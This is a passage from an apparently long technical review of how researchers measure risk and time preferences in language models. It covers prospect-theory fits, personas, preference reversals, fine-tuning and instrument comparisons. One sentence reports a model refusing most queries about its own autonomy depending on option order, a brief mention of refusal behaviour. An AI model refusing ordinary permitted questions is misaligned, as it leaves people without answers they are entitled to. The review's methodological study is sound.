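| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 | 0.115 |
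| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | 0.134 |

For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, the predicted share of safe choices was wrong by more than 25 percentage points on average, so their parameters mean very little. The loss-aversion values of 0.010, and probably the one of 4.000, are limits set by the fitting procedure.

A lower α means more risk aversion, and every model's α is below the human value, so Wang and colleagues have the comparison backwards when they describe the models with a reliable fit as slightly less risk averse than people. Even the corrected comparison is unreliable, because their formula has no separate parameter for choice sharpness. More risk aversion also makes the predicted choices more random, as it does with CRRA utility and a fixed amount of noise, so a model that answers noisily can get a low α without being cautious.

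To replace the numerical probabilities with words, Wang and colleagues first measured what 14 phrases meant to each model. They had the model choose between a prize with a numerical probability and the same prize with a probability described in words, such as "somewhat likely". If a model chose the numerical option 40% of the time when its probability was 60%, and 80% of the time when it was 70%, interpolating to an even split would put the phrase at 62.5%. The models ranked the phrases in much the same order but gave them different values. Wang and colleagues then put the best-matching phrases into the original lotteries and refitted the parameters.

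The exponent α stayed fairly stable for most models, but loss aversion and probability weighting changed substantially. Qwen2.5 32B was steadier than Mistral 7B, whose estimates hit the limits in some versions. The changes had no clear pattern. For example, using phrases made prospect theory fit Qwen2.5 7B worse but Qwen2.5 14B better.

Wang and colleagues treat these changes as a failure to make the same choices when the probabilities are equivalent. That is reasonable for gains, because any dislike of vague odds would already have lowered the value the model gave the phrase in the matching step. It is less certain for losses, because the matching questions were only about winning. A model might interpret "unlikely" as one probability for a prize and another for a loss, and this difference would then appear in the fit as a change in loss aversion.

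### Personas and corrective instructions

Telling models whom to imitate changed their answers surprisingly little in a study by Bini and colleagues, even though the instruction was meant to change them. They asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences, 100 times each. Adding a sentence that told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on average. Telling it to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points.

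Bini and colleagues also tried longer corrections on the three questions about prospect theory. One combined the rational-investor sentence with a four-step procedure: list every possible level of final wealth, calculate its utility, multiply by its probability, and add up the results. This didn't reduce the biases. Another combined the same sentence with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and an instruction to avoid the mistakes described. This lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20.

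Bini and colleagues attribute the damage done by the summary to information overload. But the four-step procedure was also long and did no comparable damage, so the summary's content probably matters too. It describes what people usually choose, and a model may be more likely to repeat an answer it has just read, even if the answer comes with a warning.

### A steadier preference or a habit of calculating?

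A reasoning model that gives the same answer in every wording may have a steadier preference than other models, or it may calculate the expected values each time. Ge and colleagues' three pairs can't distinguish well between these explanations. In the gain versions, anyone with an r between about −0.24 and 0.27 chooses the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs. People in that range could value a 50% chance of $100 at anywhere from $39 to $57.

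Fitting prospect theory to the answers doesn't help. For GPT-5.1, Ge and colleagues report an α of 0.87, which suggests mild risk aversion, but a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which suggests risk seeking. Combined with the corresponding values of γ, both the estimate and the interval predict that the model chooses the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the fitted parameters as precise.

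Ge and colleagues' comparison of open models is more useful. In three pairs of related models from the Qwen and Olmo families, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning followed expected value much more closely than the conversational version. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference. However, their appendix notes that the developers of Olmo 3 7B Instruct began its fine-tuning from an early version of Olmo 3 7B Think, which already followed expected value. The conversational model had therefore received some of the reasoning training and still chose differently. Whether a model works out the answer before responding may matter more than whether it has been trained to reason.

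Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive answers, so they turned off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason without calculating expected values. A model that followed expected value would have α, λ and γ all equal to 1, and neither of these two came close. This is another hint that stability normally comes from calculation. But the study did not test the two models without the instruction, and a model might take the instruction as a request to answer like an ordinary person.

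Calculation can't fully explain the models' choices. Mikaelson and colleagues found that several frontier models valued a gamble well below its expected value when the stakes reached $10 million, which a model that only calculated expected value would not do. Buchanan and Foster's small check with written reasoning suggests the same. A model that compared only expected returns would have a β of zero, but the four estimates ranged from 0.0039 to 0.0097. Finance textbooks don't tell an investor to ignore risk, so a model that reasons about portfolios has no simple formula for making the choice.

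The explanation that models calculate expected values therefore fits best when the prompt asks about a plain lottery and states all the probabilities and payoffs. Gambles with equal expected values would test this better. A model with a steady preference should choose the same gamble regardless of wording or order. If the model relied on calculation instead, the expected values would give it no reason to prefer one gamble, so small changes in the prompt could change its choice.

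### Recognising a published question

A model may also give a stable answer because it has read the question before. Bini and colleagues used the psychologists' original questions, which appear in many papers and textbooks. They found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more correct answers about probabilities and evidence. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered all ten questions about probabilities and evidence, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

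Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. Both results could be explained by models recognizing the questions from textbooks. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to a question about beliefs, but for a question about preferences they can only report what most people chose. A model that remembers more of a textbook will therefore look more rational on belief questions and more human on preference questions.

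Some of Bini and colleagues' other evidence is harder to attribute to memory, because it comes from questions whose answers aren't in any textbook. They showed six models the price charts of 1,000 stocks and asked how much of an endowment to invest in each. The larger models' investments depended more on visually striking price movements, which also influence people's investments.

Changing the payoffs can test more directly whether a model recognises the classic gambles. Ge and colleagues altered the gambles for this reason, but only slightly. Kahneman and Tversky had offered a 33% chance of 2,500 or a 34% chance of 2,400. Ge and colleagues' first pair divides both payoffs by 25 but keeps the unusual probabilities, which a model could easily recognise.

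A better test changes the payoffs enough that the answer a model remembers becomes a poor choice. Another of Kahneman and Tversky's questions offers an 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000, and most people take the sure amount. The table shows how three hypothetical models would respond if a researcher changed only the sure amount.

| Sure amount | Repeats the published answer | Follows expected value | Has an r of 0.3 |
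|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Sure amount | Gamble | Sure amount |
| 500 | Sure amount | Gamble | Gamble |
| 3,300 | Sure amount | Sure amount | Sure amount |

A model that takes the sure amount in the original question may be relying on memory or may be mildly risk averse. Mild risk aversion can't explain the same choice in the version with 500, which would require an r of at least 0.89.

A researcher can also keep the numbers and change the story, for example by turning the gamble into a choice between two delivery routes. This tests whether the model calculates only when the question looks like an economics exercise. An unchanged answer is easier to interpret than a changed one, since a change may mean that the model recognised the lottery or that its risk preferences differ when goods are at stake, as people's often do.

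### Training models to decide alike

Developers can also try to train away the effects of framing. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 public datasets and asked each model for the probability of some event, such as a student dropping out. They then asked whether to act or hold, given the cost of each kind of mistake. Acting has the lower expected cost if the probability of the event is at least

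p* = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

If unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Yamin and colleagues presented every decision in eight ways, all with the same threshold, including as insurance, a bet, a trade, and a choice between a certain and an uncertain payment.

This design separates two mistakes. A model may change its estimate of the probability when only the costs have changed, or it may choose an action that doesn't follow from its own estimate. Before fine-tuning, the models made both. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned them to keep their original estimate and take the action with the lower expected cost. The training omitted some subjects and framings, and in certain runs it omitted an entire class of similar framings. The models became substantially more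 coherent, and in many cases the improvement carried over to the omitted subjects and framings.

In a separate experiment, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the support takes to arrange. Models trained to notice when a cost was missing learned to name it, but became worse at decisions with complete information. For five of the six models, they got better results by using one fine-tuned model to check for missing costs and another to decide.

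Yamin and colleagues' training made small models much less sensitive to framing, but it did so by teaching them to compare expected costs. If the costs are amounts of money, the eight framings are equivalent only for a risk-neutral chooser. Suppose someone has $2,000 and an r of 0.5, and can pay $100 for protection against a loss of $1,100. A risk-neutral person would pay once the probability of the loss reached about 9.1%, but she pays once it reaches 7.7%. If she is instead offered a choice between a sure $100 and receiving $1,100 if the event occurs, the risk-neutral threshold for giving up the sure payment is also 9.1%, but she waits until the probability reaches 10.1%. At a probability of 9%, she buys the protection and also takes the sure $100. Both choices follow from the same attitude to risk, but the training would correct her decision to buy the protection. A company that used this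 method on a cautious model would probably make it both more consistent and less cautious.

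## Do choosing, pricing and self-description agree?

A researcher who wants to know which of two gambles a model prefers can ask it to choose one or to price both. If one utility function produced all the answers, the two methods would give the same ranking. People's choices and prices often give different rankings. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave volunteers pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. The opposite pattern, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, was much rarer.

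### Why people's choices and prices differ

One explanation is that payoffs get more weight when the answer is also in dollars. Suppose two bets, an 80% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $20, each have an expected value of $4. Someone who chooses with an r of 0.1 values them at $3.90 and $3.34 and takes the safer one. If naming a price draws her attention to the prizes and she answers as if r were −0.1, she prices the safer bet at $4.08 and the riskier one at $4.63. Because the expected values are equal, this small shift in r is enough to reverse the ranking.

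Another explanation needs no shift in preferences at all. As O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out, choices and prices both contain random error, and the errors need not be equally large. In their model, a gamble is worth y* to someone, and she compares it with a sure amount y:

P(chooses the sure amount) = F_c(y − y*)

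P(prices the gamble below y) = F_v(y − y*)

F_c and F_v are the cumulative distributions of the errors in choices and in prices. Suppose a person values a gamble at $45, the sure amount is $40, and her errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of $20 for choices and $10 for prices. She takes the sure $40 in 40% of her choices but prices the gamble below $40 only 31% of the time, so she looks more risk averse when choosing, even though her valuation of the gamble hasn't changed. If the sure amount were $50, she would take it in 60% of her choices and price the gamble below $50 69% of the time, so she would look more risk averse when pricing.

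This explanation has a limit, because symmetric errors can pull a probability toward 50% but not past it. If someone with stable preferences chooses the safer option more than half the time, she must also price it higher at least half the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove this for a single chooser, including when she prices two gambles separately.

Experiments on people rarely contain enough repeated answers to test this for one person, so O'Donoghue and colleagues compared groups. People favoured the safer option more often in choices than in valuations in 72% of 323 earlier experiments and in 80% of another 424. But even under their strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, they could rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second.

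The second set also linked each person's choices to her valuations, allowing a more sensitive test. Assuming normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, but the differences had no overall direction. People were more risk averse in choices than in valuations when they compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, but less so when the gamble had three outcomes. So the usual summary, that people are more cautious when choosing than when pricing, is too simple.

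Language models suit the single-chooser test better than people do, because a researcher can repeat each question often enough to estimate both probabilities directly.

### Choices and prices from four models

In 2026, one researcher posted a preregistered experiment of this kind on an online forum as unreviewed work in progress and asked readers to criticize the method. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered questions about 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer and a riskier bet of similar expected value. Eight more pairs, in which one gamble was clearly better, served as a check. For each pair, the model chose a bet in one query and gave a selling price for each bet in a separate query. Across three prompt formats, the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and ten repetitions, the four models answered 25,920 queries in total.

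Let p be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and q the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet has the higher price, with ties split evenly. The rate of disagreement is

D = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, D is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The first product, 0.52, is disagreement in the human direction (choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher), and the second, 0.07, is disagreement in the opposite direction.

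Some of this disagreement could come from how we pair the answers, since no choice is tied to a particular price. Suppose a model chooses the safer bet in 80 of 100 choices and prices it higher in 35 of 100 comparisons. Even with the most favourable pairing, only 35 pairs can agree on the safer bet and 20 on the riskier one, so at least 45 must disagree. The lower bound on the disagreement rate is the difference between p and q, here 0.45.

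A high D alone proves little, because a model that chose and priced by tossing coins would have a D of 0.5. Both shares would also be 0.5, but the lower bound would be zero and the disagreement would split equally between the two directions. The lower bound and the direction of disagreement are therefore more informative than D.

| Average over the four models, standard format | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
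|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Total disagreement at the lowest setting is close to what coin-tossing would give, but about four fifths of it is in the human direction. All four models disagreed less at the highest setting, with the largest drop for Claude and the smallest for GPT-5.5. Most of the drop came from steadier answers. The disagreement above the lower bound fell by 10.6 percentage points, from 14.2 to 3.6, while the lower bound fell by 7.1.

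The lower bound is somewhat inflated, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of p or q. With ten choices and ten price comparisons per pair, a model that answered at random would show an average gap of about 17 points between the two. Chance gaps would be equally common in both directions, so the excess of gaps in the direction humans show is stronger evidence that choices and prices differ systematically.

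Whether this amounts to a true reversal is harder to say. The formula for D can be rewritten as

D = ½ − 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

When choices and prices favour the same bet, both brackets have the same sign and D is at most 0.5. A chooser with stable preferences and symmetric errors therefore cannot have a D above 0.5. The example with 0.59 rules out such a chooser, but an average of 48.4% doesn't. A model that chose the safer bet 80% of the time, and whose prices favoured neither bet, would disagree 40% of the time in the human direction and 10% in the other, almost exactly the rates at the lowest setting. The averages could also combine many pairs with a D well above 0.5 and many well below it, so the rates for individual pairs matter more than the overall figure.

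This problem can arise in practice because of ties. The experiment treats prices within 25 cents of each other as equal, and many models price gambles at their expected value. Suppose a model prices two bets at $4 each and, being indifferent, always chooses the safer one. Its q is 0.5, so it gets a D of 0.5, a lower bound of 0.5, and disagreement entirely in the human direction, even though it has not reversed any preference. Excluding ties, or reporting how often they occur, would show how much of the result comes from them.

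Other simple explanations fit less well. The author balanced the order of the options exactly, no model refused outright, and disagreement was low on the pairs where one gamble was clearly better. Naming a price may make the prize more prominent to a model, as it may for people. But a model could also use one rule for choosing and another for pricing, or reproduce a pattern from published accounts of preference reversals. The author concludes that the experiment can't separate these explanations. Using gambles that look nothing like the classic ones would help test whether models are reproducing the published pattern.

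### Lists, letters and numbers

A multiple price list is a set of choices, but it also resembles pricing, because its result is the amount at which the chooser switches. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe several experiments in which some people made a single choice and others saw the same choice as one row of a list. People generally took the safer option more often when the choice stood alone. In one experiment, the effect was clear for a sure $3 against an 80% chance of $4, but not for a 50% chance of $3 against a 40% chance of $4. Lists may therefore distort comparisons with a sure amount more than comparisons between two gambles.

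Mikaelson and colleagues compared the two formats and found that older OpenAI models were also less cautious with a full list than with separate pairs, but three frontier models were not. Scores from the two formats are therefore interchangeable for some models but not others, and a researcher can find out which only by trying both.

Whether the answer is a letter or a number also matters, because models tend to show position bias when choosing letters and to favour a few values when giving numbers. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, asked 50 models 100 times each to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Nine answered 7 every time, including Gemma 2 2B, which invested nothing when offered a gamble, and Qwen1.5 14B, which invested about two thirds of its money. These models' ratings seem to reflect a preference for the number 7 rather than their willingness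 to take risks.

### The investment question

The gamble in that study comes from an experiment by the economists Gneezy and Potters. The model has $10 and can invest any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the investment and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount invested. If the winnings come on top of the stake, each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral chooser would invest everything.

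Assuming that the $10 is all the chooser's wealth, CRRA utility gives an investment of x dollars when

((10 + 2.5x) / (10 − x))^r = 1.23

Investing $1 corresponds to an r of 0.63, $3 to 0.23 and $5 to 0.14. A model that invests $5, half its money, looks cautious on this task, but an r of 0.14 would produce four safe choices on the Holt-Laury list, the same as risk neutrality. The investment question distinguishes mild degrees of risk aversion well, but the Holt-Laury list is better for strong ones. Averaging the raw scores from the two tasks would mix very different scales.

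The wording is also ambiguous. If "win two and a half times the amount you bet" includes the original stake, each dollar invested loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral chooser invests nothing. A model could invest nothing because it is extremely cautious or because it read the sentence this way. Some of Yi 6B's answers must also have been unusable, because their spread is too large for them all to be between $0 and $10.

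### Does the declared type predict the choices?

Ouyang and colleagues also defined risk-loving, risk-neutral and risk-averse for the models and asked them which they were. In two more tasks, the models chose among six coin-flip gambles in the style of Eckel and Grossman, ranging from a sure $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70, and gave a score from 0 to 10 for how much of $100 to put into a stock fund instead of Treasury bonds.

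In 46 of the 50 models, one type made up more than half of the self-descriptions. Averaging the published results for those models gives this table:

| Usual self-description | Models | Risk rating (0–10) | Amount invested of $10 | Gamble chosen (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | Stock-fund score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-loving | 5 | 7.2 | $6.83 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Risk-neutral | 18 | 6.4 | $4.58 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
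| Risk-averse | 23 | 6.0 | $3.76 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Three of the four columns are in the expected order, so the declared type is somewhat informative about groups of models, but it is a poor guide to any single model. Models that mostly called themselves risk-neutral invested from $1.00 to $9.56. Claude 3.5 Haiku always called itself risk-averse and GPT-4 Turbo always called itself risk-neutral, yet they invested $4.88 and $4.87 on average and gave nearly the same ratings, 5.04 and 5.00.

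Some models contradicted themselves. Zephyr 7B called itself risk-averse in 99% of its answers but also gave the highest average risk rating of all 50 models, 8.11. Gemma 7B called itself risk-averse 89% of the time but always picked the sixth of six gambles, which has the same average payoff as the fifth but more risk. That gamble was listed last, so position bias could explain the choice.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that self-descriptions "reliably translate into decision-making patterns". Their regressions, which compare models within the same family, support a weaker claim. A higher share of risk-loving answers predicted larger investments, but the amount invested did not differ detectably between models that called themselves risk-averse and those that called themselves risk-neutral. For the six gambles and the stock fund, risk-averse answers predicted more caution, but risk-loving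 answers did not predict the models' choices.

An earlier version of the work, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), reported that the declared type did predict how much 30 models invested. Its investment question offered a 50% chance of doubling the stake and a 50% chance of losing it. Such a bet gains nothing on average, so anyone at all risk averse should invest nothing, and the three types should behave very differently. In the later version's question, a mildly risk-averse chooser still invests a good deal, so a label with only three values can't predict the amount closely.

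Each task gave fairly repeatable results. When Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the original ranking of the models explained between 45% and 95% of the variation in the new ranking. A task can therefore give stable results without measuring the same thing as the other tasks.

### Alignment training and caution

Differences between instruments matter more when a researcher uses the instruments to judge the effect of training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on three sets of roughly 60 questions each, with approved answers that were harmless in one set, helpful in another and honest in the third. They trained one version on each set and a fourth on all three.

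| Version | Calls itself risk-averse | Risk rating (0–10) | Amount invested of $10 | Gamble chosen (1–6) | Stock-fund score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 100% | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 100% | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 100% | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 100% | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

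After training on all three sets, the model was more cautious on every instrument. The helpful version always called itself risk-averse, invested less and chose a safer gamble, but it also rated itself more willing to take risks and put more into the stock fund. Someone using only one of these instruments could therefore conclude that training for helpfulness made the model more cautious or less cautious, depending on the instrument.

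The gap between self-description and behaviour was even clearer when the prompt assigned a risk type. The honest version gave an average risk rating of 9.87 when told it was risk-loving and 3.12 when told it was risk-averse. But it invested $4.01 in the first case and $4.33 in the second, and chose the same one of the six gambles every time. The version trained on all three sets invested nothing whichever type the prompt assigned. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as caution that instructions can't easily override, but the model may simply have stopped responding to that part of the prompt.

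They then trained GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on the full set and compared the five models before and after. A gain of ten percentage points on the ethics questions was associated with investing about $0.81 less out of $10, and with more caution on the other three tasks. GPT-4o, which already answered more than 90% of the ethics questions correctly, changed little.

Ouyang and colleagues call this a causal effect of ethical alignment. Their results show that this training changed the models' answers, but are less convincing about why. The relationship is based on five models, and training on a small set of examples can have side effects. Mistral's accuracy on sentiment questions, for example, fell from 70% to 17%. Training models on an equally small set of neutral examples would show how much of the caution comes from the ethical content.

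### When can the scores be averaged?

Averaging across instruments helps when they measure the same preference with different errors. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and valuations partly for this reason. In the data they analysed, the correlation between the two across people was usually between 0.31 and 0.42. They interpret these figures as lower bounds on the correlation between the underlying preferences, because noise in the answers reduces the measured correlation.

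A researcher should first convert the answers to a common scale. The row where a model switches in a choice list, the price it puts on a gamble and the amount it invests can each give an estimate of the risk-aversion coefficient r, though the payoffs should be of similar size if r changes with the stakes. A risk rating of 7 or the label "risk-averse" doesn't correspond to a particular r, so it should be reported separately.

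The converted scores should then rank models the same way, and if larger stakes, a new instruction or fine-tuning moves one score toward caution, the others should also move toward caution. In Mistral's helpful version, the risk rating, amount invested and stock-fund score each changed by between 0.7 and 1.1 points out of 10, but two rose and one fell. Averaging the changes hides this disagreement, because it gives an increase of only about 0.3 points.

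Researchers have to compare choices and prices one pair of gambles at a time. If both favour the same gamble and differ only in how often, unequal noise may fully explain the difference, and a joint estimate that allows for it is reasonable. If a model reliably chooses one gamble but reliably prices the other higher, no single r describes both answers. The researcher should then report the two separately and use the one that matches the model's job. That means choices for an assistant that picks between funds, and prices for one that bids in auctions.

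## How large must a change be before these instruments can show it?

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on cautious insurance decisions, and the assistant then becomes a little less willing to wait for larger payments. The training may have made it less patient, or it may have made its choices less random, changed how often it picks the option labeled A, or shifted its answers as any fine-tuning on short questions would. To separate these possibilities, the company has to define the change it is looking for and work out how small a change it can detect with its questions.

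### The change to estimate

Let θ be a risk or time parameter in a domain that the training examples leave out, such as the discount rate k for an assistant trained on insurance. The company fine-tunes two copies of the same model. One copy learns from the cautious decisions. The control copy learns from examples with the same format, length and balance of labels, but without a consistent attitude to risk. The change due to the cautious content is

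effect = (θ_trained − θ_original) − (θ_control − θ_original)

Suppose k is 0.002 in the original model, 0.005 in the trained copy and 0.004 in the control. k has risen by 0.003 in the trained copy, but it has also risen by 0.002 in the control, so the cautious content accounts for only 0.001 of the rise. Subtracting the control's change from the trained copy's cancels the original value and leaves θ_trained − θ_control. The original value is still worth measuring, because a large change in the control suggests that the format of the training matters.

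Good controls are hard to write. Random answers would teach the model to choose at random, and answers that follow expected value would teach it risk neutrality, which is also an attitude to risk. Instead, the company could write questions that state which policy the customer has already picked and train the model to repeat that pick, with cautious and risky picks equally common. It could also train two copies of the model toward opposite attitudes and compare them, so that any effects common to both kinds of training cancel out.

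### Two versions of one model

Buchanan and Foster's two versions of Llama 3.1 8B are close to such a pair. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the logit gap that a chooser with the target β would have, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its gap closer to that value. On new pairs of portfolios, the estimated β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017 put both targets outside, though the differences are far too small to affect an investment.

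The new pairs were the same kind of question as the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether the attitude spread to anything else. The two versions also differ in more than β. The one with the lower β was trained for five passes through the examples instead of two, was trained on twice as many pairs of equally good portfolios, and had a different target for κ.

Buchanan and Foster report no control fine-tune and no repeated runs with different random seeds. But they also trained both targets with an earlier method, and the two methods' estimates of β agree to within about 0.0001. This suggests that β doesn't vary much between training runs, at least for portfolios.

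For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the trained version with the lower β would give up about 0.04 percentage points of return to reduce the standard deviation to 20%, and the other trained version would give up about 2.5. Rewording the question changed the untrained model's answer from 5.3 percentage points to 0.1. The trained versions' β values differ by about 0.0045, half the 0.009 difference that rewording alone produced.

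It isn't clear whether training the model to a β of 0.0045 raised or lowered its risk aversion. The original model's β was 0.0091 in the standard wording, which would mean that training roughly halved it, but 0.0002 in the compact wording, which would mean a large increase.

Buchanan and Foster report the other wordings only for untrained models, so the effect of rewording on the trained versions is unknown. It may be smaller, because β is a ratio of two slopes and both were tiny in the untrained model. That model's slope for risk (κβ) fell by about 0.00035 between the standard and compact wordings. The same fall in the version trained to 0.0045, whose κ is 0.72, would lower β by only about 0.0005. But if the effect of wording grows in proportion to κ, β could change as much as it did in the untrained model. Testing the trained versions with the other two wordings would settle the question.

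### Sharper choices can look like a new attitude

The training raised κ from 0.039 to 1.00 in the version with the lower β and to 0.72 in the other. This rise changes choices even if the attitude to risk stays the same. Suppose one portfolio is better than another by 2 units of utility, which equals 2 points of return. The model chooses the better portfolio 1/(1 + exp(−0.08)) = 52% of the time when κ is 0.04 and 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 88% of the time when κ is 1.

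This can look like more caution or less, depending on the questions. If the safer portfolio is better by 2 in seven of ten pairs and the riskier one is better by 2 in the other three, the share of safe choices rises from 51% to 65%. If the counts are reversed, it falls from 49% to 35%.

In Buchanan and Foster's example of a 5% return against a riskier 12%, their estimates imply that the original Llama chooses the riskier portfolio 53% of the time and the version trained to 0.0045 chooses it 97%. Changing only κ would raise the share from 53% to 91%. Most of the increase therefore comes from sharper choices, so a researcher should compare β rather than the share of safe choices.

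Training can unintentionally raise κ. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* trains models to imitate choices generated from a target utility function. If the correct answer in such examples is always the option with the higher utility, training rewards confidence even when the two options are almost equally good.

Sharper choices can also change a model's scores on consistency tests. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions toward the same β of 0.0001, with κ targets of 1, 2 and 4. The versions scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 on the test of irrelevant alternatives. At the highest κ, adding an inferior third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about three.

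Training can increase or decrease position bias. When the training method did not penalize this bias, a target β of 0.0001 led Llama to treat identical portfolios less equally, but a target of 0.0045 raised its reflexivity index from 0.84 to 0.997.

Fine-tuning might also change which questions a model answers. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of queries about its own autonomy when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. If cautious training made a model refuse more often, its remaining answers would cover a different mix of questions than before.

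### Why a lottery and a health question share no unit

Changes in r and in a model's stated willingness to skip a medical check-up are measured in different units, so researchers often standardise them by dividing each change by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose r rises from 0.2 to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, while willingness to skip a check-up falls from 3.2 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standardised changes are 1 and 2 in size. The change in willingness therefore looks twice as large, although a drop of 0.2 on a seven-point scale would hardly matter.

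Standardising therefore helps researchers compare how easily two sets of questions can detect a change, but it doesn't put the attitudes on one scale. The result also depends on which standard deviation they divide by. If a model gives the same rating every time, the standard deviation across repeats is zero, and dividing by it makes even the smallest change infinitely large.

Mikaelson and colleagues standardise the gamble instead. For a gamble with even odds, they calculate

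u = (c − L) / (H − L)

where c is the certainty equivalent, L is the worse payoff and H is the better one. Risk neutrality is 0.5 in any currency. The discount as a share of expected value would be a poor alternative, because it can't exceed 15% for a gamble between $85 and $115 but can reach 100% for a gamble between nothing and $200.

The same attitude can still give very different values of u. A chooser with an r of 0.5 values the $85 or $115 gamble at $99.43, which makes u about 0.48. She values the other gamble at $50, which makes u 0.25. Mikaelson and colleagues deal with this by measuring how each model values bare gambles with different payoffs and spreads. They then compare each model's answers in a story with its valuation of a similar bare gamble.

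It is still unclear what the payoffs are worth to the model. In one of their stories, an AI system can make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of making 80 or 10, which averages 45. Claude Opus 5 chose the 14, which puts its u at about 0.06 or lower and makes it look extremely risk averse. But it explained that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If that is right, it might also choose 14 over a guaranteed 80, and its answer would have little to do with risk.

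*Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu, 2026) proposes isolating attitudes to risk by first matching each prize, without any risk, to a sum of money of equal value. Suppose someone values a trip to Rome at $3,000, one to New York at $2,950 and one to Barcelona at $2,800. If she is risk neutral about money, she prefers a sure $2,950 to an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800, which is worth $2,900 to her. If she also prefers an even chance of Rome or Barcelona to a sure trip to New York, she is more tolerant of risk with city trips than with money. Her valuation of the trips can't explain the difference, because the sums of money match them.

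A researcher could do the same with a language model by finding health outcomes and sums of money that it values equally, then offering it gambles over both. She would have to repeat the matching after fine-tuning, which might change how much the model values health. She also shouldn't assume that all health outcomes belong to one domain and all sums of money to another. In Dillenberger and Lu's example, the same traveller treats risks with mountain holidays like risks with money, but treats risks with another kind of holiday differently. Their work is theoretical and doesn't test language models.

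### Weak transfer or a blunt instrument?

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* uses the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Scale (DOSPERT) to test whether models trained on lottery choices show the same attitude to other risks. On this questionnaire, people rate how likely they would be to take financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. The financial items are about betting and investing, so training on lotteries would probably affect them most. If responses to the health items changed less, little of the trained attitude may have carried over, or the items may not be sensitive enough to show it.

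A model that already gives the lowest rating to riding a motorcycle without a helmet can't show more caution on that item. Whole-number ratings also hide small changes, as rounded prices do. With an open model, though, a researcher can read the probability of each rating and calculate the average.

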